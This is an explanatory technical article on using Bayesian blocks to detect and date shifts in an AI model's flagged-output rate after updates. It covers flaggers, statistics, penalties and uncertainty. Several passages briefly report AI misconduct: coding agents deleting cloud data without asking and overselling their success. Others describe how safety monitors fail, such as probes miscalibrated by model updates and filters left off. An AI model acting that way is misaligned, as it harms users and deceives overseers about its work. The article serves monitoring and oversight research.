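# Bayesian blocks for detecting when a deployed model's flagged-output rate shifts after an update

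## Flagged outputs, model updates and the change to be detected

Bayesian blocks is a statistical method from astronomy for finding when the rate of an event changed. It takes a record of event times, such as the arrival times of photons at a telescope, and divides it into blocks within which the rate looks constant. The boundaries between blocks are the method's estimates of when the rate changed. The analyst does not have to choose the number or length of the blocks in advance. *The Bayesian Block Algorithm* (Scargle, Norris and colleagues, 2013) describes the method's use on data from the Fermi Gamma Ray Space Telescope, in which astronomers look for gamma-ray bursts and flares from active galaxies.

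A company that runs a large language model can keep a similar record, a long sequence of outputs in which an automatic check has marked a few as harmful. The company also changes the model every few months or more often, and a change meant to improve coding or tone may raise or lower the share of outputs that harass someone or report unfinished work as done. Bayesian blocks might detect and date such a shift, but whether it can depends a good deal on how rare the marked outputs are and what else changed in the same weeks.

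### How an output gets a flag

A flag marks an output that an automatic classifier or a human reviewer has judged harmful. Whatever assigns the flags is called a flagger, and there are several kinds. A text classifier is a model trained to score text against a policy. A judging model is a general-purpose language model that is given the written policy and an output to grade. A probe uses the numbers that the deployed model computes internally while generating text, and scores patterns in them that are associated with harmful content.

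Real systems combine these. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a probe that takes little compute, screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which evaluates the question and answer together. Because the second stage corrects the first, the first can be allowed to flag too much. The first stage can therefore flag an exchange that the second does not, so anyone counting flags over time has to use the same stage throughout.

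Outputs can also be flagged after a conversation has ended. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) had GPT-5 Thinking grade samples of past ChatGPT conversations, judging only the last assistant turn and using a fixed prompt for each kind of misbehaviour. Flagging past conversations makes it easier to compare models, since the same flagger can grade traffic from before and after an update.

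The flagged-output rate only estimates the harmful-output rate, the true share of harmful outputs, and an update can disrupt the flagger itself. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that the flag rate of a probe set to a 1% target rose from 1.01% to 15.12% when the underlying model changed.

### Shares and counts

The flagged-output rate is the number of flagged outputs divided by the number of outputs checked. If a service records 40 flags from 100,000 outputs on Monday and 80 from 200,000 on Tuesday, the count doubles but the rate stays at 0.04%. A new model may well draw extra traffic, so raw counts are likely to be most misleading just after an update.

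Companies publish raw counts. Anthropic's transparency hub lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, and 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child exploitation. It doesn't list how many accounts or messages were screened, so nobody can calculate a rate from these figures, and a higher figure for the next half-year might only reflect a larger user base. The figures also concern what users did more than what the model wrote.

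The flagged-output rate has to be calculated by dividing flags by outputs checked, which can be far fewer than outputs produced. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers did not run on traffic from its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. That traffic came to around 133 million exchanges, and the setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so none of those exchanges could have produced a flag. Including them in the divisor would have made the rate too low, then caused a spurious jump once the classifiers came on.

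Statisticians call the opportunity for events to occur *exposure*. Here, exposure is the number of outputs checked, and it can replace time as the measure of the record's length, from the first output checked to the last. Scargle and colleagues note that Bayesian blocks easily accommodates gaps and variable exposure, which is an advantage for this kind of record, provided somebody logged the exposure.

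### What counts as an update

An update is any change to the deployed system. The simplest is a version swap, in which one model replaces another. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also lists fine-tuning (further training on new examples), quantization (storing the model's numbers at lower precision), distillation (training one model to imitate another), further reinforcement learning (training by reward), and changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede each conversation).

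A provider can make any of these changes without announcing it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracked the probabilities that commercial endpoints (the addresses through which customers' software queries a model) returned for each piece of output text. This tracking detected one change on xAI's grok-4 between July and October 2025, one on GPT-4o as served by Microsoft's Azure between June and December, and three on an open model served by the cloud company Nebius between August and October. On another endpoint, the decoded text changed while the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text into pieces. Detecting that a model has changed is a different task from detecting a shift in its flagged-output rate, since the rate can stay the same after an update or shift without one.

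### Events, rates and change-points

An *event* is one occurrence of the thing under study, here one flagged output. If the 2,517th output checked is flagged, there is an event at position 2,517. The *rate* is the expected number of events per unit of exposure, so 32 expected flags per 100,000 outputs is a rate of 0.00032 per output.

A *Poisson process* is a stream of events that occur independently of one another, so a flag on one output does not change the chance of a flag on the next. A user who sends the same forbidden request twenty times violates this assumption. At a constant rate of 32 flags per 100,000 outputs, one batch of 100,000 might contain 27 flags and the next 36. Neither count would be surprising, because the standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its expected value, here about 5.7. Strictly, the count is binomial, since each output is either flagged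 or not, but at rates this low the two distributions are nearly the same.

The *likelihood* of a rate is the probability of the observed data if that rate were the true one. For $k$ flags in $n$ outputs at rate $\lambda$ it is

$$P(k \mid \lambda, n) = \frac{(\lambda n)^k e^{-\lambda n}}{k!}.$$

If 3 of 1,000 outputs are flagged, the probability of that result is 0.224 under a flag rate of 0.003 and 0.061 under a rate of 0.001, so the data favour the higher rate by a factor of about 3.7. Bayesian blocks makes many comparisons of this kind, between one constant rate for a stretch of outputs and two different rates for its parts.

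A *change-point* is the moment at which the underlying rate changes. If the rate is 32 per 100,000 for the first half-million outputs and 70 per 100,000 from then on, the change-point lies just after output 500,000. The online notebook *Change-Point Problems* (2011) describes a property that is usually constant but changes abruptly if it changes at all. But if a company moves users to a new version over two weeks, the flagged-output rate changes gradually, so there is no single change-point. The notebook treats separately the "offline" case, where the analyst has all the data and looks back over them. Bayesian blocks in its usual form is an offline method.

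### Published rates, 2025 and 2026

The best public figures for live traffic come from Williams and colleagues. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, across four successive "Thinking" models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The sample covers users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and leaves out enterprise customers and software that calls the models directly. The table gives flagged assistant turns per 100,000 for five of the nine disallowed-content categories that the study compared across all four models.

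| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

The rates range from one in a million to about one in a thousand, and an observer can learn more from an update when the rate is higher. The rate of flagged harassment roughly doubled between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. With 100,000 outputs checked from each model, the count would rise from about 32 flags to about 70, a difference nearly four times the expected Poisson scatter. The extremism rate rose by a far larger factor, but the same number of checks would yield perhaps no flags and then two, a difference that often occurs by chance.

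More recent figures from OpenAI are mostly forecasts. The company has the new model regenerate the last reply in old conversations, then grades the result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicts about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% of turns for GPT-5.5 to 0.07%. The difference between 8.6 and the 63.4 in the table does not show that harassment fell sevenfold, because 8.6 comes from a simulation and 63.4 was measured. OpenAI also reports significant changes to its simulation pipeline since the previous card. In the same card, GPT-5.6 Sol fails about 29% of a set of test prompts on gore, but OpenAI built that set from difficult cases and warns that its error rates do not represent average traffic.

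For coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a user's behalf, the flagged-output rate depends heavily on how serious an action must be to be flagged. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares two models on 54,218 replayed tasks from the company's own staff. Severity 3 or above means conduct that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Flags at that level fell from 73 tasks (0.135%) with GPT-5.6 Sol to 34 (0.063%) with GPT-6 Astra, while flags at severity 1 or 2 fell from 19.46% to 13.62%. Because the milder flags are over a hundred times as common, a change in their rate would be detectable from a far shorter record.

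Flag rates from live monitoring of agents vary widely. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that, by OpenAI's account, tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, or between 1 and 10 per 100,000 runs. Many of those alerts came from employees deliberately testing the system. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that the agent severely oversold its success in 1.8% of sessions in a public dataset. A session can contain many outputs, so that figure is a poor guide to the rate per output.

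Much of a low flagged-output rate can be error. Anthropic reports that its two-stage system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, the technical paper, gives 0.05% as a share of production traffic, which is almost the same if nearly all traffic is harmless.) That is 50 mistaken refusals per 100,000 queries, close to the harassment rates in the table. The flaggers and policies differ, but a flagger that erred this often on a category this rare would produce roughly as many false flags as true ones.

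### Two observers

A developer knows the date of each update, has full logs, and wants to know whether the flagged-output rate changed, by how much and why. For a single dated update, comparing the rates before and after may be enough. A method that searches for unknown dates becomes useful when the record of updates is incomplete or lists many changes close together. Williams and colleagues say that system-prompt updates and other adjustments during each deployment confound their own comparison of rates within and between versions. If a detected boundary falls nine days before the version swap, the swap is a poor explanation for the change. A boundary on the day of the swap shows only that the two coincided, and to learn the cause the developer would have to run both models on the same prompts.

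An outside auditor or a customer may have neither the dates nor the logs. Their main questions are whether the flag rate changed and when, followed by how much it changed. They mostly can't determine why. A customer can flag the outputs it receives, but at the rates in the table, a customer with 10,000 outputs a month would have seen about three harassment flags a month before the GPT-5.1 swap and seven after it. Counts that small are weak evidence of a change.

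An auditor without access to user traffic has to send prompts and grade the replies. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) formalises this problem as a test that runs while the replies come in and allows for changes too small to matter. In its case studies on toxicity and translation quality, hundreds of prompts were enough to detect a change. At the rates above, hundreds of ordinary prompts would usually yield no flags, so an audit of that size needs graded scores or prompts that provoke the behaviour.

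Williams and colleagues ran a larger version, replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, on each of three models. The resulting rates differed from the live ones by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when using recent private data. Comparing the replayed rates correctly identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time. Most of the real shifts between versions were smaller than a factor of 2.44. Some of the error should cancel when an auditor compares two models on the same prompts, but the 63.9% figure suggests that much of it remains.

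### Earlier uses of the method

As of December 2026, no known published work applies Bayesian blocks to the flagged outputs of a language model. The method's recent uses are in physics and astronomy. *A Low-energy Threshold and Multi-messenger Trigger System for the JUNO Experiment* (2026) uses it to detect the burst of neutrinos from a supernova, and *Probing Periodic and Aperiodic Variability of X-ray Sources* (2025) uses it to find flares and dips in X-ray sources.

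Some work on language models addresses related problems. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that operators should use change-point detection to monitor deployed models, including for shifts in refusals and safety after updates. The article is a position piece with no experiments, and it does not mention Bayesian blocks. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) fits a Bayesian change-point model, but within a single generated text, to locate the step at which the likely final answer switches.

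The closest analogue comes from a particle detector. *An automated algorithmic method to mitigate long-term variations* (2025) ran Bayesian blocks on a year of counting rates from the sixteen modules of the GRAPES-3 muon telescope, to date changes in the instrument's own efficiency. The method returned 71 blocks, between four and five per module. The physicists then used their own rules to decide which of the method's dates to keep. They removed the blocks that appeared in all sixteen modules at once and merged change-points less than 30 days apart, which left six periods for the year. A shift common to every module presumably comes from outside the instrument, and a company with several flaggers could compare them in the same way.

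## Theory: how Bayesian blocks places its boundaries

Bayesian blocks picks the highest-scoring of all the ways to divide a record into blocks. The score adds up each block's fitness, which measures how well a constant rate describes the block, and subtracts a fixed penalty per block. *Studies in Astronomical Time Series Analysis* (Scargle, 1998) introduced the method for photon counts. *Studies in Astronomical Time Series Analysis. VI. Bayesian Block Representations* (Scargle, Norris and colleagues, 2012) improved the search and changed the score, and the usual software follows this later version.

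### The fitness of a block

Consider a block of $T$ checked outputs with $N$ flags, in which every output has the same small chance $\lambda$ of a flag. Each flagged output contributes a factor $\lambda$ to the likelihood. Each unflagged output contributes $1-\lambda$, which is almost exactly $e^{-\lambda}$ when $\lambda$ is small. The product over the whole block is close to $\lambda^N e^{-\lambda T}$, and its logarithm is

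$$\ln L(\lambda) = N \ln \lambda - \lambda T.$$

The likelihood here is the probability of flags at exactly the observed positions. The Poisson formula in the previous section has extra factors because it gives the probability of a given number of flags in the batch, regardless of their positions.

Nobody knows $\lambda$, so the method uses the value that makes the likelihood largest. The slope of the log-likelihood is $N/\lambda - T$, which is zero at $\lambda = N/T$, the block's own flag rate. With that rate the log-likelihood becomes $N \ln (N/T) - N$. Added up over all the blocks, the $-N$ terms always come to minus the total number of flags, whatever the cuts. They can't favour one partition over another, so Scargle and colleagues drop them, which leaves the fitness:

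$$f(N,T) = N(\ln N - \ln T).$$

(The 2026 paper on *A Low-energy Threshold and Multi-messenger Trigger System for the JUNO Experiment* keeps the extra term, which yields the same blocks.)

A block's fitness depends only on its length and the number of flags in it. A block of a million outputs with a hundred flags therefore has the same fitness whether the flags are spread throughout or bunched at one end. The bunching affects the total only when a cut separates the bunch from the rest. The unit of length doesn't affect which partition is best, because counting in thousands of outputs adds the same constant to every partition's total.

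A fitness value means little by itself. What matters is the gain, the rise in total fitness when one block becomes two. Suppose a service records 200 flags in 1,000,000 outputs, or 2 per 10,000. An update then raises the rate to 3 per 10,000, and the next 500,000 outputs produce 150 flags. The gain from a boundary at the update is

$$200 \ln \frac{200}{1{,}000{,}000} + 150 \ln \frac{150}{500{,}000} - 350 \ln \frac{350}{1{,}500{,}000} = 6.87.$$

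An analyst who looked earlier, after only 250,000 outputs and 75 flags since the update, would have found a gain of 4.20. Both gains assume that the flags arrive in exactly the expected numbers and are evenly spaced, which would not happen in a real record.

### Outputs that are either flagged or not

The Poisson model is only an approximation here. For $M$ outputs, each with probability $p$ of a flag, the exact likelihood is $p^N(1-p)^{M-N}$. Its maximum is at $p = N/M$, and the fitness is

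$$f(N,M) = N \ln \frac{N}{M} + (M-N)\ln\left(1-\frac{N}{M}\right).$$

The first term is the earlier formula with $M$ in place of $T$. When flags are rare, the second term is approximately $-N + N^2/2M$. The $-N$ again does not affect the choice of cuts, and $N^2/2M$ is only 0.02 for 200 flags in a million outputs. In the example, the gain changes from 6.867 to 6.869.

The event formula and the either-or formula give different results when the flag rate is high. Suppose the same 200 flags came from 1,000 outputs and the 150 from the next 500, raising the rate from 20% to 30%. The event formula still gives a gain of 6.87, since only the relative lengths matter, but the either-or formula gives 9.07. The event formula understates the gain because Poisson counts vary more than either-or outcomes do. An analyst can use whichever formula is more convenient for harassment or self-harm at a few dozen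 flags per 100,000, but the either-or formula is clearly better for the mild flags on coding agents, which OpenAI found in 13% to 19% of replayed tasks.

### The prior on blocks, and the penalty

Two rates always fit at least as well as one, so a gain is never negative. If fitness alone decided, the method would keep cutting until every flag had a block to itself. The 1998 version put no explicit prior on the number of blocks, which amounts to treating all numbers as equally probable. Scargle and colleagues consider this unreasonable in most settings, and they adopt a geometric prior:

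$$P(N_{\text{blocks}}) \propto \gamma^{N_{\text{blocks}}}, \qquad \gamma < 1.$$

The prior makes each additional block less probable by the same factor $\gamma$. The algorithm maximises the logarithm of likelihood times prior, and the prior contributes $N_{\text{blocks}}\ln\gamma$ to that logarithm. Because $\gamma < 1$, this term is negative, so the prior subtracts a constant penalty, $-\ln\gamma$, from the fitness of each block. The software calls this penalty `ncp_prior`. A split adds one block, so it is worth making only if its gain in fitness exceeds the penalty.

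Scargle and colleagues chose penalties by running the method on simulated records with no change in them, and fitted a formula to the results:

$$\text{penalty} = 4 - \ln\left(73.53\, p_0\, N^{-0.478}\right),$$

where $p_0$ is the intended false-alarm probability and $N$ the number of flags in the record. With $p_0 = 0.05$ the penalty is 5.38 for 275 flags and 5.50 for 350. After 250,000 outputs the gain of 4.20 falls short, so the method reports one block and no change. After 500,000 outputs the gain of 6.87 is large enough, and the method reports a boundary. Under the same even spacing, the gain overtakes the penalty about 353,000 outputs after the update.

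The journal article omits the logarithm from the formula, an error Scargle and colleagues corrected in their shorter 2013 paper. Without the logarithm, the penalty for 275 flags would be 3.75, and the method would have accepted the split at 4.20. Current users have the right version. *M-EPDet* (2026), which describes software for finding new X-ray sources with the Einstein Probe telescope, uses the corrected formula and stores its values in a lookup table.

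A penalty of 5.50 corresponds to a $\gamma$ of about 1/244, which makes each further change 244 times less probable than stopping. That would be an odd belief about a service that updates its model every month, so the penalty makes more sense as a guard against false alarms. *Bayesian Block Histogramming for High Energy Physics* (Pollack, Bhattacharya and Schmitt, 2019), which used the method to choose histogram bins, reports that it occasionally produced a single very narrow block on small data sets, such as one with 500 entries. A higher penalty removed the narrow block but risked making all the other blocks coarser. A record of 350 flags is a similarly small data set.

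### Searching all the partitions

The method divides the record into cells, normally one for each flag. Each cell extends halfway to the neighbouring flag on either side, and boundaries can fall only between cells. At 2 flags per 10,000 outputs, the possible boundaries are therefore about 5,000 outputs apart. This spacing matters little, because moving a boundary within the gap between two neighbouring flags barely changes the fitness.

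Length is measured in outputs checked, so a period without checking has zero length. Scargle and colleagues recommend closing such gaps before the analysis and restoring them afterwards. If a boundary falls at a gap, the rate changed somewhere between the last output checked before the gap and the first one checked after it, but the data don't show exactly when.

With 350 flags there are 349 places for a boundary, each used or unused, which makes $2^{349}$ partitions, or about $10^{105}$. Scargle and colleagues give the number for $N$ cells as $2^N$, but the exact figure is $2^{N-1}$ because the start of the record always begins a block. No computer could try every partition, so the method uses dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones.

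The programme adds one cell at a time and keeps two lists. After $R$ cells, `best(R)` holds the highest score that any partition of those cells can reach, and `last(R)` holds the number of the cell at which the final block of that partition begins. For each new cell the programme tries every possible start $r$ for the final block:

$$\text{best}(R) = \max_{1 \le r \le R}\left[\text{best}(r-1) + f(r,\ldots,R) - \text{penalty}\right], \qquad \text{best}(0)=0.$$

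The algorithm records the best $r$ in `last(R)`. A cell can also be a batch of outputs. For example, suppose three equal batches have 20, 22 and 45 flags, with length measured in batches and the penalty set at 5.

| Batches included | Start of final block | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Batch 1 | **54.91** |
| 1–2 | Batch 1 | **122.87** |
| 1–2 | Batch 2 | 117.92 |
| 1–3 | Batch 1 | 287.95 |
| 1–3 | Batch 2 | 285.19 |
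| 1–3 | Batch 3 | **289.17** |

The scores in bold go into `best`, and `last` becomes 1, 1, 3. To find the blocks, the program reads `last` backwards. The final entry is 3, so batch 3 is its own block. For the remaining batches, `last(2)` is 1, so batches 1 and 2 form one block. The program never had to score the partition with each batch in its own block, because batches 1 and 2 had already scored better as one block than as two, and batch 3 doesn't affect that comparison.

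That step relies on the theorem that removing the last block from an optimal partition leaves an optimal partition of the remaining cells. If it didn't, some other partition of those cells would score higher, and adding the last block back would give a better partition of the whole record than the optimal one, which is a contradiction. Jackson, Scargle and colleagues prove this in *An Algorithm for Optimal Partitioning of Data on an Interval* for any fitness that is the sum of the blocks' scores. Additivity is essential because, if one block's score depended on the rate in its neighbour, a change at the end of the record could alter the best arrangement at the beginning.

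For $N$ cells, the programme evaluates $1 + 2 + \ldots + N$ candidate blocks, or about $N^2/2$. With one cell per flag, 350 flags give 61,425 candidate blocks. Giving each of the 1,500,000 outputs its own cell would give more than a trillion, with almost no benefit.

The method can use the same lists while data are still arriving. As long as `last(R)` equals 1, the best partition is a single block, and the first larger value signals a change. Later flags can still move the boundary, although Scargle and colleagues report that boundaries more or less stop moving once the programme has found a few later ones.

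Because of how the cells are defined, every block in the event version must contain at least one flag, so this version cannot represent a rate of zero, even when an update stops the flags altogether. The Python library Astropy, whose Bayesian blocks function is widely used in astronomy, also measures the record only from the first flag to the last when the analyst supplies just the positions of flags. If 500,000 clean outputs follow such an update, a boundary at the update would have a gain of 81, but the software would leave those outputs out of the record. The either-or version accepts unflagged outputs as cells, so the analyst can avoid the problem by entering the last output checked as a cell without a flag.

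### Why the greedy search of 1998 was not enough

Scargle's original search was greedy, meaning it made the best single cut available at each step and never reconsidered it. It first looked for the best place to cut the whole record in two. If the data favoured that cut, it repeated the procedure on each part until the data favoured no further cuts.

A greedy search, which adds one cut at a time, can miss a temporary change. Suppose an update doubles the flag rate from 2 to 4 per 10,000, and the company rolls it back after 500,000 outputs, with a million outputs at the old rate on either side. Each of the three stretches then contains 200 flags. A single cut at either end of the high-rate period has a gain of only 5.68, because the other side of the cut mixes outputs at both rates. The penalty per cut for 600 flags is 5.76, so a greedy search using the same fitness and penalty would stop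 immediately and report no change. Two cuts together have a gain of 29.2 against a combined penalty of 11.5, so the dynamic programme finds them.

Jackson and colleagues write that greedy searches "often find significantly suboptimal partitions" in practice. They add that the exact search takes no longer, since the number of steps grows as $N^2$ for both.

The greedy version also had trouble deciding when to stop splitting. Scargle found that large data sets contained many possible splits that the data favoured only slightly, and he likened deciding on them to flipping a coin. He suggested either setting a minimum number of photons per block or requiring stronger odds before any split, roughly equal to the number of distinguishable positions in the record. He thought the second idea probably had no Bayesian justification, but it worked in his numerical experiments. The penalty in the later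 version has a similar effect.

### Maximised likelihood and evidence

The usual form of Bayesian blocks is only partly Bayesian, because its fitness uses the single best rate for each block. A fully Bayesian comparison would use the evidence, which is the probability of the data averaged over the block's possible rates, weighted by how plausible each rate was beforehand. The 1998 paper used the evidence. The later paper gives formulas for both but generally recommends the maximised likelihood, because it is simple and requires no prior on rates.

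A convenient choice for the weighting is a gamma distribution, a family of curves over positive numbers with a shape $\alpha$ and a mean $\alpha/\beta$. The average then has an exact formula:

$$E(N,T) = \frac{\beta^{\alpha}}{\Gamma(\alpha)} \cdot \frac{\Gamma(N+\alpha)}{(T+\beta)^{N+\alpha}},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers ($\Gamma(n+1) = n!$). In the example, let the shape be 1 and the mean 2 per 10,000, so that $\beta$ is 5,000 outputs. The evidence ratio for a boundary fixed at the update is

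$$\frac{E(200,\,1{,}000{,}000)\; E(150,\,500{,}000)}{E(350,\,1{,}500{,}000)} \approx 88.$$

When the likelihoods are averaged over the possible rates, they favour two rates over one by 88 to 1. The maximised likelihoods favour two rates by $e^{6.87}$, or about 960 to 1. The averaged ratio is eleven times smaller because the two-rate model has an extra unknown rate, and most of the values that this rate might have taken fit the data badly. Those values lower the average likelihood but don't affect the maximum. Statisticians call the reduction an Ockham factor, since it favours the simpler model without any separate penalty.

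The result depends on the prior for the rates, sometimes severely when flags are rare. If the gamma prior has a mean of 1 per 1,000, the ratio is 51 to 1 in favour of a change. With a mean of 1 per 100, it is 6.5 to 1. Scargle's 1998 prior was flat, with all rates from 0 to 100% equally plausible, and under that prior the ratio for the same flags is about 15 to 1 against a change. A flat prior puts only a tiny share of its weight on rates below 1 in 1,000, so adding a second rate that small greatly lowers the evidence for a change. Scargle compared two versions of his formula, found that they nearly agreed, and took this as a sign that the details of the prior matter little. His gamma-ray burst had about 29,000 photons and odds that he called astronomically large, so the prior could hardly have changed the answer. With a few hundred flags, the prior can change the answer, so any report of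 an evidence ratio should also state the prior.

Astropy computes the maximised likelihood, using the formula $N(\ln N - \ln T)$ for its `events` option and the either-or formula for `regular_events`, and subtracts the penalty for each block. The package that Pollack and colleagues wrote for particle physicists also maximises the likelihood. None of Astropy's built-in fitness functions computes the evidence, but users can supply their own. An evidence function would be fairly easy to add, since the log evidence sums over blocks and the same dynamic programme can maximise it. Astropy's *bayesian_blocks* documentation explains that an analyst can set the penalty directly, or through $\gamma$ or $p_0$, and that a direct setting overrides the other two.

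### When the boundary could lie anywhere

The ratio of 88 to 1 is valid only if the analyst had a reason to test for a change at output 1,000,000 before seeing the flags, as a developer who knows when the update happened would. It isn't valid for an auditor who searched the whole record and picked the most striking place, because even a record with a constant rate contains some place that looks like a change.

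Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, describe it for particle searches, in which an experimenter scans a range of masses for an excess. The significance calculated at the mass with the most significant excess overstates the evidence, and the correction depends on how much of the range the experimenter scanned.

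The Bayesian calculation makes the correction by also averaging over the boundary's position. If all positions are equally plausible beforehand, the evidence for a change somewhere is the mean of the evidence ratios at every possible boundary. In the example, most positions give low ratios. The ratio is 88 at output 1,000,000, about 37 at 950,000 and under 6 at 800,000. The mean over all 1,500,000 outputs is about 7, assuming evenly spaced flags.

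| | 250,000 outputs after the update | 500,000 outputs after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Flags since the update | 75 | 150 |
| Gain | 4.20 | 6.87 |
| Penalty | 5.38 | 5.50 |
| Split | No | Yes |
| Ratio of maximised likelihoods | 67 to 1 | 960 to 1 |
| Evidence ratio, boundary fixed at the update | 7.6 to 1 | 88 to 1 |
| Evidence ratio, boundary anywhere | About 1 to 1 | About 7 to 1 |

*The look-elsewhere effect from a unified Bayesian and frequentist perspective* (Bayer and Seljak, 2020) relates the correction, which here lowers 88 to 7, to a ratio of volumes: the range of values possible before seeing the data, divided by the range still plausible afterwards. The boundary could have been at any of 1,500,000 outputs, and the data confine it to an effective width of about 124,000. The ratio is about 12, and 88 divided by 12 is a little over 7.

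Allowing for the unknown rates and the unknown position lowers the ratio from 960 to 7, a drop of 4.9 in its logarithm. The penalty at that point is 5.5. In the earlier case the drop is 4.2 and the penalty is 5.4. So the penalty roughly replaces the averaging that the maximised likelihood leaves out, and is somewhat stricter. That seems reasonable for routine use, but neither a gain minus a penalty nor the 7 to 1 ratio should be read as the probability of a change. The ratio first has to be multiplied by the prior odds that the rate changed at all.

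What counts as "elsewhere" is partly a matter of judgement. Grosso and colleagues note that a physicist can count the places in one distribution, in all the related searches or in a laboratory's whole programme, and they ask authors to state which they used. A company that runs Bayesian blocks separately on nine categories of harmful output has nine chances of a false alarm, and the penalty for a single record does not correct for the other eight.

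One alternative is to analyse the categories jointly. Scargle and colleagues describe a version for several series that requires them all to change at the same moments and adds their fitnesses. This can reveal changes that cancel in a pooled count. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, for example, the live rate of flagged harassment rose while that of violent wrongdoing fell. With 100,000 outputs from each model, pooling the two categories gives a gain of 1.7 for a boundary at the swap, because the rise and the fall largely offset each other. Calculating the gain for each category separately and adding the two gives 9.3. The joint version needs its own penalty because the second series adds a second set of rates.

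### Stating the uncertainty of a boundary's position

The software returns each boundary as a single number, which suggests far more precision than the data usually support. To estimate the uncertainty, Scargle and colleagues propose moving one boundary along the record while holding the others fixed, and calculating the total fitness at each position. Fitness is a logarithm, so exponentiating it and scaling the results to add up to 1 gives an approximate probability for each position. This method does not account for the neighbouring boundaries moving as well. They warn against using the bootstrap here, which re-runs an analysis on random resamples of the data, because the resamples contain duplicate events that produce spurious blocks.

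*Exact posterior distributions over the segmentation space and model selection* (Rigaill, Lebarbier and Robin, 2010) also gives an exact calculation, which sums over every partition into a given number of blocks instead of keeping only the best one. To find the probability that a certain block starts at position $t$, multiply the total evidence for all the ways to cut the data before $t$ by the total for all the ways to cut the data from $t$ onwards, then divide by the total for the whole record. For $K$ blocks and $n$ data points this takes about $Kn^2$ steps, so it is practical for a record divided into a few hundred batches. Computing the evidence requires a prior for the rates, and the probabilities are conditional on the number of blocks being right.

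With a single boundary, the sum is short. In the example with 150 flags after the update, using the gamma prior and evenly spaced flags, 90% of the probability lies between about output 740,000 and output 1,140,000. The interval extends further to the left, where flags are sparser. It covers eight days at 50,000 outputs a day, so if the company had also changed the system prompt two days before the update, it could not distinguish the effects of the two changes from the flags alone.

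A longer record gives better estimates of the two rates, but only flags near the boundary help much in locating it, and in this example the interval would never shrink below about 230,000 outputs. A larger shift is easier to locate. A change from 2 to 4 per 10,000 would have an interval about a third as wide. A useful report of a boundary therefore gives the interval as well as the best position, and includes a check of every known update inside the interval.

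## Simulation: false alarms, missed changes and delay

No theory gives the exact penalty that will hold false alarms to a chosen rate, so Scargle and colleagues found it by simulation, and many users have since run their own simulations. The simulated data were photons, neutrinos or Gaussian noise. Nobody seems to have published a similar simulation for flags on a language model, so the figures for flags in this section are calculations.

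### Setting the penalty on records with no change

The analyst generates a record of $N$ random events with a constant rate, so the correct answer is a single block, then runs the method with a range of penalties and picks the smallest one that keeps false alarms at or below a chosen frequency, such as 5%. Scargle and colleagues averaged the result over many random records, repeated this for different values of $N$, and fitted the formula in the previous section, $4 - \ln(73.53\, p_0\, N^{-0.478})$.

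At a 5% false-alarm probability, the penalty is 4.90 for 100 flags, 6.00 for 1,000 and 7.10 for 10,000. It rises with the number of flags because a longer record has more places where random variation can look like a change. Lowering the false-alarm probability from 5% to 1% raises the penalty by 1.6.

The formula in the journal article is missing a logarithm, so for $p_0 = 0.01$ and $N = 1{,}000$ it gives a penalty of 3.97 instead of 7.61. By the corrected formula, using a penalty of 3.97 on a record that long would raise a false alarm about 38% of the time. Scargle and colleagues credit Peter Williams of the Center for Astrophysics at Harvard with finding the error. The code published with the article was correct, so the mistake affects only people who copied the formula from the page.

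The symbol $p_0$ is also easy to misread, because the article defines it in two ways. It first defines $p_0$ as one minus the false-alarm probability, which would make it 0.95 for a 5% target. Later it calls $p_0$ the false-positive rate and puts 0.01 or 0.05 into the formula, which is the correct usage. For 1,000 flags, entering 0.95 instead of 0.05 would give a penalty of 3.06 instead of 6.00.

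Scargle and colleagues also describe one minus the false-alarm probability as the chance that a reported change-point is statistically significant. The chance that the change is real can be much lower. Suppose a company analyses 100 records, 10 of which contain a real shift, and the method catches half of those shifts. At a 5% false-alarm probability, the other 90 records would produce about 4.5 false boundaries on average, alongside the five real ones, so nearly half of the reported boundaries would be false.

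A record that spans several updates may need a higher penalty, since each reported boundary could be wrong. Scargle and colleagues suggest treating the boundaries as independent detections. If the first run finds three and the analyst wants a 95% chance that all three are right, each needs a probability of $0.95^{1/3}$, or 98.3%. The false-alarm probability is then set to 1.7%, which raises the penalty for 1,000 flags from 6.00 to 7.08. The analyst repeats this until the boundaries stop changing. The procedure cut the number of blocks from 13 to 9 in one energy channel of a gamma-ray burst and changed nothing in the other three. Scargle and colleagues admit that the detections aren't really independent and call the procedure ad hoc.

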